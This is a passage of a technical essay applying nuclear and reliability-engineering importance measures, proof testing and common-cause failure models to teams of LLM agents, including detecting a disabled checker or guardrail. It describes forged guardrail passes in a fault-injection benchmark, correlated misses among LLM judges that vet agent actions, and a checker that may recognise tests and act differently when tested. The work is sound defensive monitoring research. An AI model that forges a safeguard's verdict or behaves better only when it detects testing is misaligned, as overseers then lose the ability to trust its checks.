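Real components seldom fail in a completely random order. In *On the Extensions of Barlow-Proschan Importance Index and System Signature* (2012), Marichal and Mathonet give a version of the score for lifetimes that may depend on each other:

score of j = Σ_A q_j(A) · [φ(A with j) − φ(A)]

Here A runs over the groups of components that do not contain j, and q_j(A) is the probability that the components in A are exactly the ones that outlast j. The differences in φ are the same as in the Shapley value, but their weights now depend on how the components tend to fail. The scores still add up to 1.

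For example, suppose the two checkers always fail one straight after the other, perhaps because they use the same model and its provider withdraws it. Suppose also that R, W and the pair of checkers are equally likely to fail first. The checkers fail first a third of the time, and C1 is the second of the two to fail in half of those cases, so its score rises from 1/12 to 1/6. R and W each score 1/3. These scores are the Owen values with the checkers grouped, so the Owen value is the better choice for a team whose checkers are likely to fail together.

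The scores of independent components can also differ from their Shapley values if some components tend to fail sooner than others. If each checker fails at a constant rate ten times that of R or W, the probability that C2 fails first and C1 second is 10/22 × 10/12, or about 0.38. Each checker then has a score of 0.38, while R and W have 0.12 each, so the checkers are the agents most likely to cause the team to fail even though they have the lowest Shapley values.

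Marichal and Mathonet prove that the score still equals the Shapley value when component lifetimes are dependent, as long as they are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any components' labels leaves the joint probabilities unchanged.

### How nuclear regulation combines the measures

In 2004, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components*, a rule that lets plant owners drop some special requirements for equipment that matters little to safety. *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), describes a method for sorting the equipment. The NRC accepted this method, with conditions, in *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), which is still the current version.

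The method starts from a probabilistic risk assessment, a large model of how accidents could happen, which usually includes fault trees. A component is a candidate for the safety-significant group if it exceeds any one of these thresholds:

- Its FV, added up over all the ways it can fail, is above 0.005.
- Its highest RAW for failing by itself is above 2.
- Its highest RAW for failing together with similar components, from a common cause, is above 20.

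The third threshold is higher because it measures the loss of several components at once. NEI illustrates the thresholds with three valves, A, B and C:

| How valve A fails | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to open | 0.002 | 1.7 |
| Fails to remain closed | 0.00002 | 1.1 |
| Closed for maintenance | 0.0035 | 1.7 |
| A, B and C all fail to open | 0.004 | 54 |
| A and B fail to open | 0.0007 | 5.6 |
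| A and C fail to open | 0.0006 | 4.9 |

Losing valve A alone multiplies the risk by at most 1.7, so the valve would seem unimportant in a test that removed one component at a time. But valve A exceeds two of the three thresholds, because the FV figures add up to about 0.011 and losing all three valves multiplies the risk by 54. Valve A is like a checker whose removal does no harm while another checker still works.

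FV and RAW catch different kinds of component. If q is the probability that component i fails and B is its Birnbaum importance, then

FV = q · B / F

RAW = 1 + (1 − q) · B / F

FV measures how much a component contributes to current risk, so a component that almost never fails has a low FV even if the whole system depends on it. Suppose the report-writing team had a publishing agent that failed once in 100,000 runs and ruined the report whenever it did. Its FV would be about 0.0005, far below the threshold, but its RAW would be almost 48. Neglecting this agent because of its low FV could be a serious mistake, since its FV stays low only while the agent remains reliable.

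RAW has the opposite weakness, because it is low for a component that already fails often. For example, a dead C2 has a RAW of 1 for uncaught errors, since failing can't make it any worse. A developer who looked only at RAW would conclude that C2 didn't matter. Its FV is 1, because a perfect C2 would catch every error. Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on the component's own reliability, so it is the same for a dead C2 as for a healthy one.

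The thresholds are partly arbitrary. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) quoted a different rule that some plants used. It put a component in the high-risk group if FV was above 0.005 and RAW above 2, or if FV was above 0.1, or if RAW was above 100. Under this rule, valve A's individual RAW of 1.7 would not have put it in the high-risk group. ACRS noted that nobody knew how the choice of thresholds affected a plant's actual risk.

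Plants therefore don't rely on the thresholds alone. NEI requires several further checks before a component can go into the low-significance group, and many of them would also make sense for a team of agents:

- Analysts calculate the scores for two harms, damage to the reactor core and a large early release of radioactivity.
- If one exaggerated estimate of flood risk dominates the total, analysts calculate the scores with and without it, so that it can't mask other components. Scoring a checker without R's failures does the same thing.
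- Analysts repeat the calculation with much higher and lower rates of human error and common-cause failure.
- A panel of experts, who also consider safety margins and layers of protection that the model may not include, makes the final decision.

An earlier NRC guide, Regulatory Guide 1.174 (1998), also warns that a component will look unimportant if the model assumes that operators will nearly always recover from its failure in time. The guide suggests recalculating the scores with all such recoveries removed. An orchestrator that fills in for missing agents can make them look unimportant in the same way.

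A ratio can also be large when the risk itself is tiny. A newer method from the Electric Power Research Institute adds absolute limits for pipes and other parts that hold pressure. One criterion puts a part in the low-significance group if it contributes less than one core-damage accident per million years. Ferrante defended the method to the NRC in *RAI Responses on TR 3002025288* (2025). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would also let plant owners use these risk models to show that some changes don't need the NRC's approval in advance.

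Developers can use the same method for teams of agents, but not the same thresholds. RAW can never exceed 1/F, where F is the baseline failure rate, because the worst possible failure rate is 100%. A reactor with a core-damage risk of one in 100,000 per year can therefore have components with a RAW as high as 100,000. In a team that fails 40% of its tasks, no agent can have a RAW above 2.5. If the team fails more than half its tasks, no agent can reach the threshold of 2, even if every task fails without that agent.

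### Where agents break the assumptions

All the calculations above treat a component as either working or failed. This suits a valve better than a writer, whose draft may be excellent, mediocre or subtly misleading. Engineers have extended the theory to multistate systems, whose components can partly fail. A simpler approach is to list several ways a component can fail, as NEI does for valve A. A developer could give a checker separate failure rates for missing an error, flagging a correct sentence and not responding. The list will probably be incomplete, because a language model can fail in ways nobody thought of.

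The theory also assumes that a working component never makes the system worse. Some agents do, and Lu and colleagues raised the success rate on office tasks by removing one. Such an agent has a RAW below 1, and an ordinary fault tree can't represent it.

A fault tree has a fixed structure, while an orchestrator may decide during the run which agents to use and in what order. Basgöze and colleagues also analyse dynamic fault trees, which can represent spares that start only after a failure, failures that matter only in a certain order, and failures that trigger others. These would suit a self-healing team that replaces agents according to a known rule. But someone still has to draw the tree in advance, without knowing what route an orchestrator will improvise when a checker stops responding.

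The assumption that failure rates are known may be the hardest to satisfy. A checker's miss rate depends on the kind of error, the subject of the draft and the wording of its instructions, and it can change when the provider updates the model. Even under stable conditions, small samples leave much uncertainty. If a checker misses 10 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 5.5% to 17.4%. If both checkers have the same miss rate, the rate of uncaught errors could be from 0.03% to 0.3%.

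A fault tree also doesn't update when an agent's behavior changes. If C2 starts approving every draft, the true rate of uncaught errors rises to 1%, but the calculated rate stays at 0.1% until somebody measures C2's miss rate again.

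## Detecting a disabled monitor or safeguard

An operator who looks only at the finished reports has little reason to measure C2's miss rate again. Suppose, as before, that W makes an error in 10% of drafts and that each working checker misses 10% of errors. If C2 stops working, the outcome changes only when W makes an error, C1 misses it and a working C2 would have caught it, which happens in 0.9% of drafts. In nearly all the others, either C1 catches the error or the draft contains none.

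### Why nobody notices

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) distinguishes active failures, which do harm at once, from latent failures, which can lie dormant for a long time until they combine with something else to get past a system's defences. Reason uses "latent failure" to mean a decision or action, usually by someone far from the eventual accident, such as a designer, manager or maintenance worker. In the running example, the latent failure is the bad edit to C2's instructions. Engineers also use the term for the resulting fault, which here is the dead checker.

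Reason cites an industry analysis that identified 387 root causes behind 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. Operators initiated only about 8% of those causes. Most arose in maintenance or in decisions by managers and organisations. Several layers of defence protect a plant against single failures, but Reason argues that they also make it opaque to the people who run it. He wanted safety specialists to look for latent failures before an accident, since accident reports come too late to prevent it.

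*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains why such defences tend to get worse over time. When a system has redundant defences, breaching one has no immediate, visible effect, so the people responsible may not notice. If they are also under pressure to cut costs, the defences are likely to degenerate systematically. For example, a developer might shorten C2's instructions to save tokens and see no change in the reports. A colleague might then move C1 to a cheaper model, also without visible harm. Each change is safe only if the other checker still works well, and the two people may not know about each other's changes. Dropping every agent with a near-zero removal score, such as MetaGPT's QA engineer, adds to the same pressure.

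The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania included a failure of this kind. On March 26, 1979, staff closed two valves during a routine test of the emergency feedwater pumps, which supply water to the steam generators if the main pumps stop. Two days later, the main pumps stopped. The emergency pumps started automatically, and 14 seconds into the accident an operator noted that they were running. He did not notice two lights showing that a valve was closed on each of the two emergency lines, which kept the water from getting through. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes, and eight minutes passed before someone discovered the problem and an operator opened the valves.

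Investigators could not establish why the valves were closed. Perhaps nobody reopened them after the test, or somebody did and they were later closed again by mistake. If nobody reopened them, the plant ran for two days without a working emergency supply, and the problem went unnoticed because the main pumps were working normally. The plant was at 97% power when the accident began.

The closed valves confused the operators but had no significant effect on the outcome. Much more harm came from a relief valve that stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes and drained cooling water from the reactor. The operators assumed this valve had shut because of a light on their panel, but the light indicated only that the power holding the valve open had gone off. Similarly, an approval from C2 is evidence that C2 returned a verdict, but not that it looked for errors.

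### Why a forged pass looks like a real one

A developer might try to find a disabled safeguard by having a language model read the trace. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AgentChaosBench, a set of 275 traces from five multi-agent applications that write database queries, books, social media posts, web pages and recruitment material. The researchers ran each application on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten injected faults. To bypass a guardrail, they overrode its verdict so that the trace recorded a pass. They then removed the markers of the injection and asked five language models to rank the most likely faults in each trace, with "no fault" as one of the options.

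This table shows the number of cases, out of 25, in which a model ranked the right fault among its top three. The last row counts the fault-free traces that the model correctly classified as fault-free.

| Condition | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool fails | 24 | 24 | 23 | 25 | 24 |
| Message to another agent times out | 6 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 23 |
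| Task goes to the wrong agent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Tool output is corrupted | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Guardrail is bypassed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No fault | 1 | 14 | 12 | 24 | 22 |

Random guessing would put the bypassed guardrail in the top three about 7 times out of 25. The models did worse because they usually answered that there was no fault. A failed tool leaves an error message in the trace, but a bypassed guardrail leaves only a pass, just as a working guardrail does for an acceptable request. To tell the two passes apart, a reader has to know that the guardrail should have blocked the request.

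The researchers also gave three of the Qwen models a trace of a fault-free run on the same input. This helped with some faults. The largest of the three recognised an overloaded context, in which an oversized response fills the model's input, 55 percentage points more often. The models did no better or slightly worse at recognising bypassed guardrails. Zhang and colleagues explain that on a harmless input, a working guardrail also records a pass.

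That explanation is hard to reconcile with their definition of the fault, in which the guardrail passes a request that violates a policy. If the requests did violate a policy, a working guardrail should have blocked them in the fault-free runs, and the traces with and without the fault would differ at that step. If the requests were harmless, the bypass changed nothing, and even a much better model could not have found it from the traces. A fault-free reference run may therefore still help to detect a disabled guardrail, as long as its input is one the guardrail should block.

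### What ordinary traffic can reveal

A single approval provides almost no evidence about whether C2 is working, but a long run of them provides more. If a working C2 never flags a clean draft, it approves the 90% of drafts that are clean and a tenth of the rest, or 91% in total. A dead C2 approves every draft. A working C2 would approve 32 drafts in a row less than 5% of the time, and 74 in a row less than once in a thousand. An alarm on C2's flag rate would therefore detect the fault fairly quickly.

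The alarm is much slower when demands are rare. If only one draft in 1,000 contained an error, it would take about 3,300 approvals in a row before the chance of a working C2 producing such a run fell below 5%. Another layer of checking also slows the alarm. If C2 read each draft only after W had corrected the errors that C1 found, 1% of the drafts reaching C2 would contain an error, and the same threshold would take 332 approvals in a row.

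Comparing the checkers' verdicts is faster when both read the original draft. Any real error that C1 flags is one that C2 should flag too. If the checkers miss errors independently, a working C2 misses a tenth of the errors that C1 finds, so the chance that it misses three in a row is one in a thousand. C1 finds an error in 9% of drafts, so it takes about 33 drafts on average to find three. The developer doesn't have to remove an agent or plant an error, but the trace has to contain each checker's separate verdict, and someone has to confirm that C1's flags are correct.

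### How many runs a removal test needs

Removing C2 and checking the final reports takes far more runs. The developer runs the full team with and without C2's verdict replaced by an approval, then compares the rates of uncaught errors. The rate rises from 0.1% to 1% if C2 works, but is 1% both times if C2 is already disabled (a risk achievement worth of 1).

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.1% and 1%, at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of runs in each arm of the comparison is

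n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. This gives about 1,060 runs with C2 and another 1,060 without it. Somebody also has to examine all 2,120 reports closely enough to find errors that the checkers missed.

The test is slow because most drafts contain no errors and C1 catches most of the errors in the others. The developer can speed up the test by planting an error in every draft or by replacing C1's verdict with an approval. Either change makes uncaught errors ten times as common, whether or not C2 works.

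| Drafts | C1's verdict | Errors that get out if C2 works | Errors that get out if C2 is dead | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Its own | 0.1% | 1% | About 1,060 per arm |
| Planted error in each | Its own | 1% | 10% | About 97 per arm |
| Ordinary | Always approves | 1% | 10% | About 97 per arm |
| Planted error in each | Always approves | 10% | 100% | 3 in total |

In the last row, the developer gives C2 drafts with planted errors and reads its verdicts. A working checker misses three planted errors in a row only one time in a thousand, so three misses are strong evidence that C2 isn't working. In the simpler version of the example, where a working checker never misses an error, one miss would be enough. The rest of the team doesn't have to run. The developer also doesn't have to search the reports, because they already know where each error is.

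Partial damage is harder to detect. Suppose C2 has started to miss half of all errors instead of a tenth. The developer could plant ten errors and investigate if C2 misses four or more. This rule would detect the damage 83% of the time and raise a false alarm 1.3% of the time. But if the miss rate has only risen from 10% to 20%, the developer would need about 86 planted errors for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The test should also include some clean drafts, because a broken checker that flags everything would catch every planted error.

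### How often to test

Engineers call a deliberate check of a standby or protective component a proof test. To decide how often to do one, they estimate how much of the time the component will be dead without anyone knowing. Suppose it fails silently at a constant rate r, only the test reveals a failure, the tests are a time T apart, and repair is immediate. A failure is about equally likely at any point between two tests, so it lasts T/2 on average before the next test finds it. The component is therefore down for a fraction of about

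rT/2

of the time, as long as rT is small.

For two independent components that engineers test at the same moment, the probability that both are down at time t after the test is about (rt)². The average over the interval is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (rt)² dt = (rT)²/3

Multiplying the two separate averages gives only (rT)²/4. The true figure is a third higher because both components' chances of being down peak at the same time, just before the next test. Testing one component halfway between tests of the other lowers the figure by 37.5%, to 5(rT)²/24, without adding any tests.

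Suppose each checker dies silently about once a year:

| | Weekly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| A given checker is down | 0.96% of the time | 4.2% of the time |
| Both are down, tested together | 0.012% (about 1 hour a year) | 0.23% (about 20 hours a year) |
| Both are down, tested alternately | 0.008% (about 40 minutes a year) | 0.14% (about 13 hours a year) |
| Average rate of uncaught errors, tested together | 0.12% | 0.19% |

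The last row counts a dead checker as missing every error. If both checkers always worked, the rate would be 0.1%. Almost twice as many errors go uncaught with monthly tests, and about a fifth more with weekly tests. Most of the increase comes from periods when one checker is dead and the other still works. Without any tests, a checker has a 63% chance of being dead after a year.

These formulas assume that failures arrive at a steady rate, as they roughly do for some mechanical parts. An agent is more likely to break when somebody changes something. An edit to C2's instructions stopped it from working, and a new model or a new format for the drafts could also have disabled it. A developer should therefore run the planted errors after every such change, and use the regular tests to catch unannounced changes, such as a provider's update to a model.

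Testing can also disable a safeguard, as it may have done at Three Mile Island. If a developer makes C1 approve everything in order to test C2, and then forgets to restore it, the test will have introduced the kind of fault it was meant to find. Giving C1 another planted error after the test would reveal this.

### Injecting faults into agent teams

Chaos engineering extends such tests from single components to whole systems. Engineers deliberately introduce failures in a production-like environment to find weaknesses before they cause real failures. Netflix pioneered the practice. Owotogbe (2025), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering*, proposes a framework for applying it to teams of agents and plans to work with the professional services firm Deloitte on criteria for certifying these teams. The paper is a plan for a doctoral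 project due to finish in December 2028, so it does not include experiments on agent teams.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a working tool that can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents and make tools or models return errors. It marks each injected fault in the trace, so a developer can compare the run with a normal one step by step. In ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, delaying one message by a second lengthened the run by a mean of 59 seconds but a median of only 6.6, so a few very slow runs account for much of the mean. Some of the slowdown may be ordinary variation, since ChatDev's agents can take a different number of steps each time.

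In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) injected faults into the tools of single agents that did tasks such as booking travel and scheduling meetings. When 15% to 20% of tool calls failed, success fell by 7.5% for simple agents and 10% for agents that also reflected on their mistakes. The simple agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective ones from 35 of 52, but these samples are too small to be sure that the simple design is better. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old.

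Most of these faults are easier to notice than a forged approval, because they cause a delay or an error message.

*When Messages Go Wrong* measured how often faults in messages between agents cause failures that nobody notices at the time. The experiments covered 100 tasks and more than 29,000 runs. A failure counted as silent if the run continued without an immediate rejection or stop and failed later. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the rate depended heavily on the fault:

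| Fault in the message | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content is missing | 76.2% |
| The content is wrong | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives again | 10.0% |
| Evidence for the final decision never arrives | 0% |
| The message misses its deadline | 0% |

In one run, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required the evidence.

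Giving evidence a second path to the deciding agent prevented most failures, but few of the silent ones, which come without an immediate warning. In the basic layout, evidence could reach the deciding agent only through the verifier, and 94.6% of the matched runs with faults failed. When evidence could also go directly to the deciding agent, 32.1% failed. Silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs, so their share of all failures rose from 18.6% to 51.6%.

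Even these figures leave out the runs most like the case of the dead C2, in which something goes wrong but the run still succeeds. In a smaller experiment on a team with the spare path, every run with an injected fault succeeded, yet in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The researchers then added a step that checked the evidence and fetched it again if it was incomplete or inconsistent. This eliminated the recorded mistakes, but because the success rate was already 100%, a removal test based on success would have given the new step a score of zero.

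Fault injection can also test whether the operator would notice a disabled safeguard. The developer replaces C2's verdicts with approvals, without telling the people who monitor the team, and measures how long they take to notice. Monitors who compare the two checkers' verdicts should notice after about 33 drafts. C1 keeps working during the test, so the expected number of extra uncaught errors is about 0.3, and the developer can avoid those by holding the reports back until the test is over.

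All these results on agent teams come from experiments in which researchers injected faults. They show that a safeguard can fail without a visible sign, but not how often this happens in deployed systems.

### When planted errors are unlike real ones

A proof test finds only the kinds of failure it was designed to find. Suppose a weekly set of planted errors consists of wrong dates and misquoted figures. C2 might catch all of them and still have lost the ability to notice a source that doesn't support the claim W attributes to it. If the weekly test can detect a fraction c of the ways in which C2 might fail, and a thorough yearly review detects the rest, C2 is down for a fraction of about

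c · rT/2 + (1 − c) · rL/2

of the time, where L is the time between reviews. With one silent failure a year and a weekly test that detects 90% of the possible failures, this comes to nearly 6%. A perfect weekly test would give about 1%. Testing every day instead would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining downtime comes from failures that the test can't detect. The developer would gain more by planting other kinds of error.

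Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. If a developer changes one figure in a good draft, the new figure obviously contradicts the text around it. W's own mistakes usually fit the rest of the draft because W wrote the draft around them. A checker might therefore catch 90% of planted errors but far fewer real ones.

A language-model checker may also recognise that it is being tested. Planted drafts might all arrive at the same hour, cover the same few subjects or contain exactly one error each. A model that responds to these patterns could check planted drafts more carefully than others, and the test would then overstate how well it checks ordinary drafts. The formulas for proof tests make no allowance for this, because equipment such as a valve can't recognise a test.

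Both problems are smaller if the developer reuses errors that W actually made. Whenever C1 catches one, the developer can save the original draft and later mix it in with C2's ordinary work, in the usual format and at irregular times. The developer can then compare C2's catch rate on these drafts with its rate on invented errors. If C2 catches 95 of 100 invented errors but only 70 of 100 real ones, the invented errors are too easy. Even 70% may be too high, because the saved drafts contain only errors that C1 caught.

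## When redundant agents fail together

The team needs a second checker only for the errors that C1 misses. Most of the calculations so far assume that the checkers miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the team has less protection than the same number of independent checkers would give.

### A spare and a copy can get the same score

Suppose again that W makes an error in 10% of drafts and each checker misses 10% of errors. C2 might be a true spare, whose misses have nothing to do with C1's, or a copy that misses exactly the errors C1 misses. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 of them with an error, these are the expected numbers of errors that get out:

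| Checkers in the team | C2 is a true spare | C2 is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 10 |
| C1 only | 10 | 10 |
| C2 only | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 100 | 100 |

The copy's leave-one-out score is exactly zero. The spare's score is 0.9 points, but a small test can easily record that as zero too. A test of 100 drafts has a 40% chance of containing no errors that only C2 catches.

Running the team without C1 would reveal a dead C2, but it wouldn't distinguish a spare from a copy, and neither does removing both checkers. The pairwise interaction is −0.081 for the spare and −0.090 for the copy, so both look like good substitutes for C1.

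A true spare and a copy of C1 differ only on the errors that C1 misses. A developer can plant 100 errors, give every draft to both checkers and compare their verdicts. C1 will miss about ten errors, of which a true spare will catch about nine and a copy will catch none.

### The beta factor

In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when several redundant components fail for one shared reason. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide that reason into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is the shared feature that exposes all the components to the root cause. If a provider's faulty update disables both checkers, the update is the root cause and the shared model is the coupling factor. Other common coupling factors are shared software, procedures and maintenance staff.

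The most widely used way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause, and the model assumes that such a failure strikes every copy at once. Applied to checkers that each miss an error with probability p, it gives the probability that all n of them miss it as

βp + (1 − βp) · [ (1 − β)p / (1 − βp) ]ⁿ

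The first term is the common cause. The second is the chance that there is no common cause but every checker misses the error separately. With p = 10%, the checkers all miss this share of errors:

| Number of checkers | β = 0 | β = 10% | β = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Extra checkers shrink only the second term, so the rate cannot fall below βp. When β is 50%, adding a second checker provides nearly all the benefit that any number of copies could.

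Silent breakdowns have a similar floor. For two components that engineers proof-test together, Rausand and Lundteigen give the fraction of time that both are down as

[(1 − β)rT]²/3 + βrT/2

where r is the failure rate and T the time between tests, as before. Two checkers that each die once a year and get monthly tests were both down for about 20 hours a year when their failures were independent. A β of 10% raises that to about 53 hours, more than two-thirds of it from common causes. The second term stays the same if the system has three components and needs two of them to work.

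Finding β is the hard part. The safety standard IEC 61508 uses a checklist of 37 questions, which gives a value between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores look arbitrary and that many questions are ambiguous.

The beta-factor model is also crude, because a common cause may reach only some of the copies. The NRC therefore uses alpha factors, which are the fractions of past failure events that affected one component, two components, and so on. If 100 failure events in a group of three checkers included 90 that affected one checker, 6 that affected two and 4 that affected all three, the alpha factors would be 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The alpha-factor model would suit a team in which two of three checkers run on the same model.

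The floor also matters when a developer chooses between running several copies of an agent and giving one agent more time to think. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) uses a simplified model in which enough copies beat the single agent at the same cost if their floor is below the error rate the single agent would still have with unlimited thinking.

### Programs written separately

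N-version programming was meant to protect software from programmers' mistakes through redundancy. Several people write the same program separately, the system runs every version, and a voter takes the majority's answer. The expected gain depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson knew of no earlier experiment that could give clear evidence on that assumption, so they tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

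Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, and in 1984 they ran all 27 on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests.

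Given their individual failure rates, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 tests if their failures had been independent. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight versions failed at once. One Virginia version failed 2,297 times and one Irvine version 936 times. By chance they would have shared about two failures, but they shared 325.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited numerical precision. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may simply be harder for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They had tested one small program, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than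 the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it fails.

This pattern can arise without any common cause when checkers find the same errors hard to catch. Suppose 80% of W's errors are easy, and each checker misses 2% of the easy errors and 42% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. Even if the two checkers' misses are independent within each group, both will miss 3.6% of all errors, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates would give 1%. A third checker lowers this to 1.5%, compared with 0.1% by the same multiplication. More checkers would keep lowering the rate, but each helps much less than its overall miss rate suggests. Language-model agents also seem to find the same things hard. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study in which the errors of 14 competent systems were concentrated in the same 141 situations.

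### Three models and a vote

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured what a vote adds in a real pipeline of agents, which looks up the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for a substance. One agent finds the agency's page, another turns it into images, and a third reads the images and returns the hazard codes. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read the images: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A voter kept every code that a majority of them reported.

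Each of the three models received nine substances ten times. Server errors ended three of the 270 calls, leaving 267 answers. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the codes on the agency's page. No model gave a wrong answer on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the other seven, GPT-5-mini was never wrong in 70 runs, Gemini was wrong in 7 of 69, and Qwen was wrong in 30 of 70.

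The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by individual models, but GPT-5-mini alone would have made no mistakes. The vote failed once, after a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, and one of them left out a code.

This rule for missing answers has an odd effect on removal scores. From the reported failures one can work out how smaller votes would have done on the seven harder substances:

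| Models in the vote | Failures in 70 runs |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| Without Qwen | 7 |
| Without Gemini | 30 |
| Without GPT-5-mini | 37 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 |

Every model, even Qwen, has a positive leave-one-out score, because dropping any one leaves two that must agree on every code. A developer relying on those scores would keep all three, although the best model alone does at least as well. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore advise comparing a redundant system with its best single agent rather than its average one.

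They also estimated failure rates for future use, on the assumption that 80% of requests concern substances with several hazard statements. Their calculation combines the models' failure rates with the chance that the voter itself fails:

failure rate = θ + (1 − θ) · Φ

Here θ is the voter's failure rate and Φ is the probability that at least two models fail. Like a common cause, θ is a floor that extra models can't lower. The results are ranges, because Tunctürk and colleagues repeated the calculation under many different starting assumptions:

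| System | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, voter fails on 0.1% of requests | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, voter fails on 5% of requests | 8.3% to 10.8% |

The vote protects against the weakest model but isn't clearly better than the best one. If the voter fails on 5% of requests, the vote also loses most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model. A developer who knocks out only the models would miss this effect, because the voter isn't one of them.

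Tunctürk and colleagues included a beta factor, but it barely changed the results because they defined it as a share of the failures of the strongest model, GPT-5-mini, which had almost none. This definition can't represent a cause of failure that affects only the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, and such a cause is the greater danger in this vote. If Qwen had failed on every request that Gemini failed on, the vote would have done about as badly as Gemini alone.

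In the experiment, Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, although we would expect about three such runs if their failures were independent. This is weak evidence that their failures are unrelated, because all of Gemini's failures came from one of the seven substances and all of Qwen's came from three others. If the substances each model failed on were picked at random, the chance of no overlap would be 4 in 7.

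The study's main weakness is its sample. Repeating a request ten times gives much less information than testing ten different substances, but the ranges above are based on counting every call as separate evidence. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the range widened to 4.8% to 40.7% for the vote and 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini. Those ranges overlap too much to show which is better.

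### Counting equivalent layers

Dependence is easier to measure with more cases. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks that read an agent's proposed action before it happens. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text, and four were language-model judges. The test set contained 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that the checks should have blocked.

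Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their misses were independent, they would have missed the same case 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 46%, far above the 1% to 10% that IEC 61508 gives for sensors. The rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges missed the same case 1.3% of the time, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

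Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

P is the share of cases that every check misses, and g is the geometric mean of the checks' separate miss rates. The formula solves gⁿ = P for n, the number of independent checks, each missing a share g, that would together miss a share P. Two checks that miss exactly the same cases are equivalent to one independent check. The two judges are equivalent to ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, independent checks, and the rules and the judge together are equivalent to about 2.1.

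Some checks can also refer an action to a human, which the figures so far count as a catch. When Yang counted referrals as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only 1.65.

A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added. Yang took every possible group of three judges and counted how many of the actions they missed a further check would catch, adding up the results over the four groups. This is the further check's leave-one-out score in the enlarged group, expressed as a count of cases. Referrals count as misses here:

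| Check added to three judges | Missed when used alone | Cases newly caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an extra set for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 |
| A separate list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The extra rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but did not improve the stack as a whole, because at least one of the three judges had already caught each action the new rules blocked. The fourth judge was about as accurate as the rules but caught only a quarter as many new cases.

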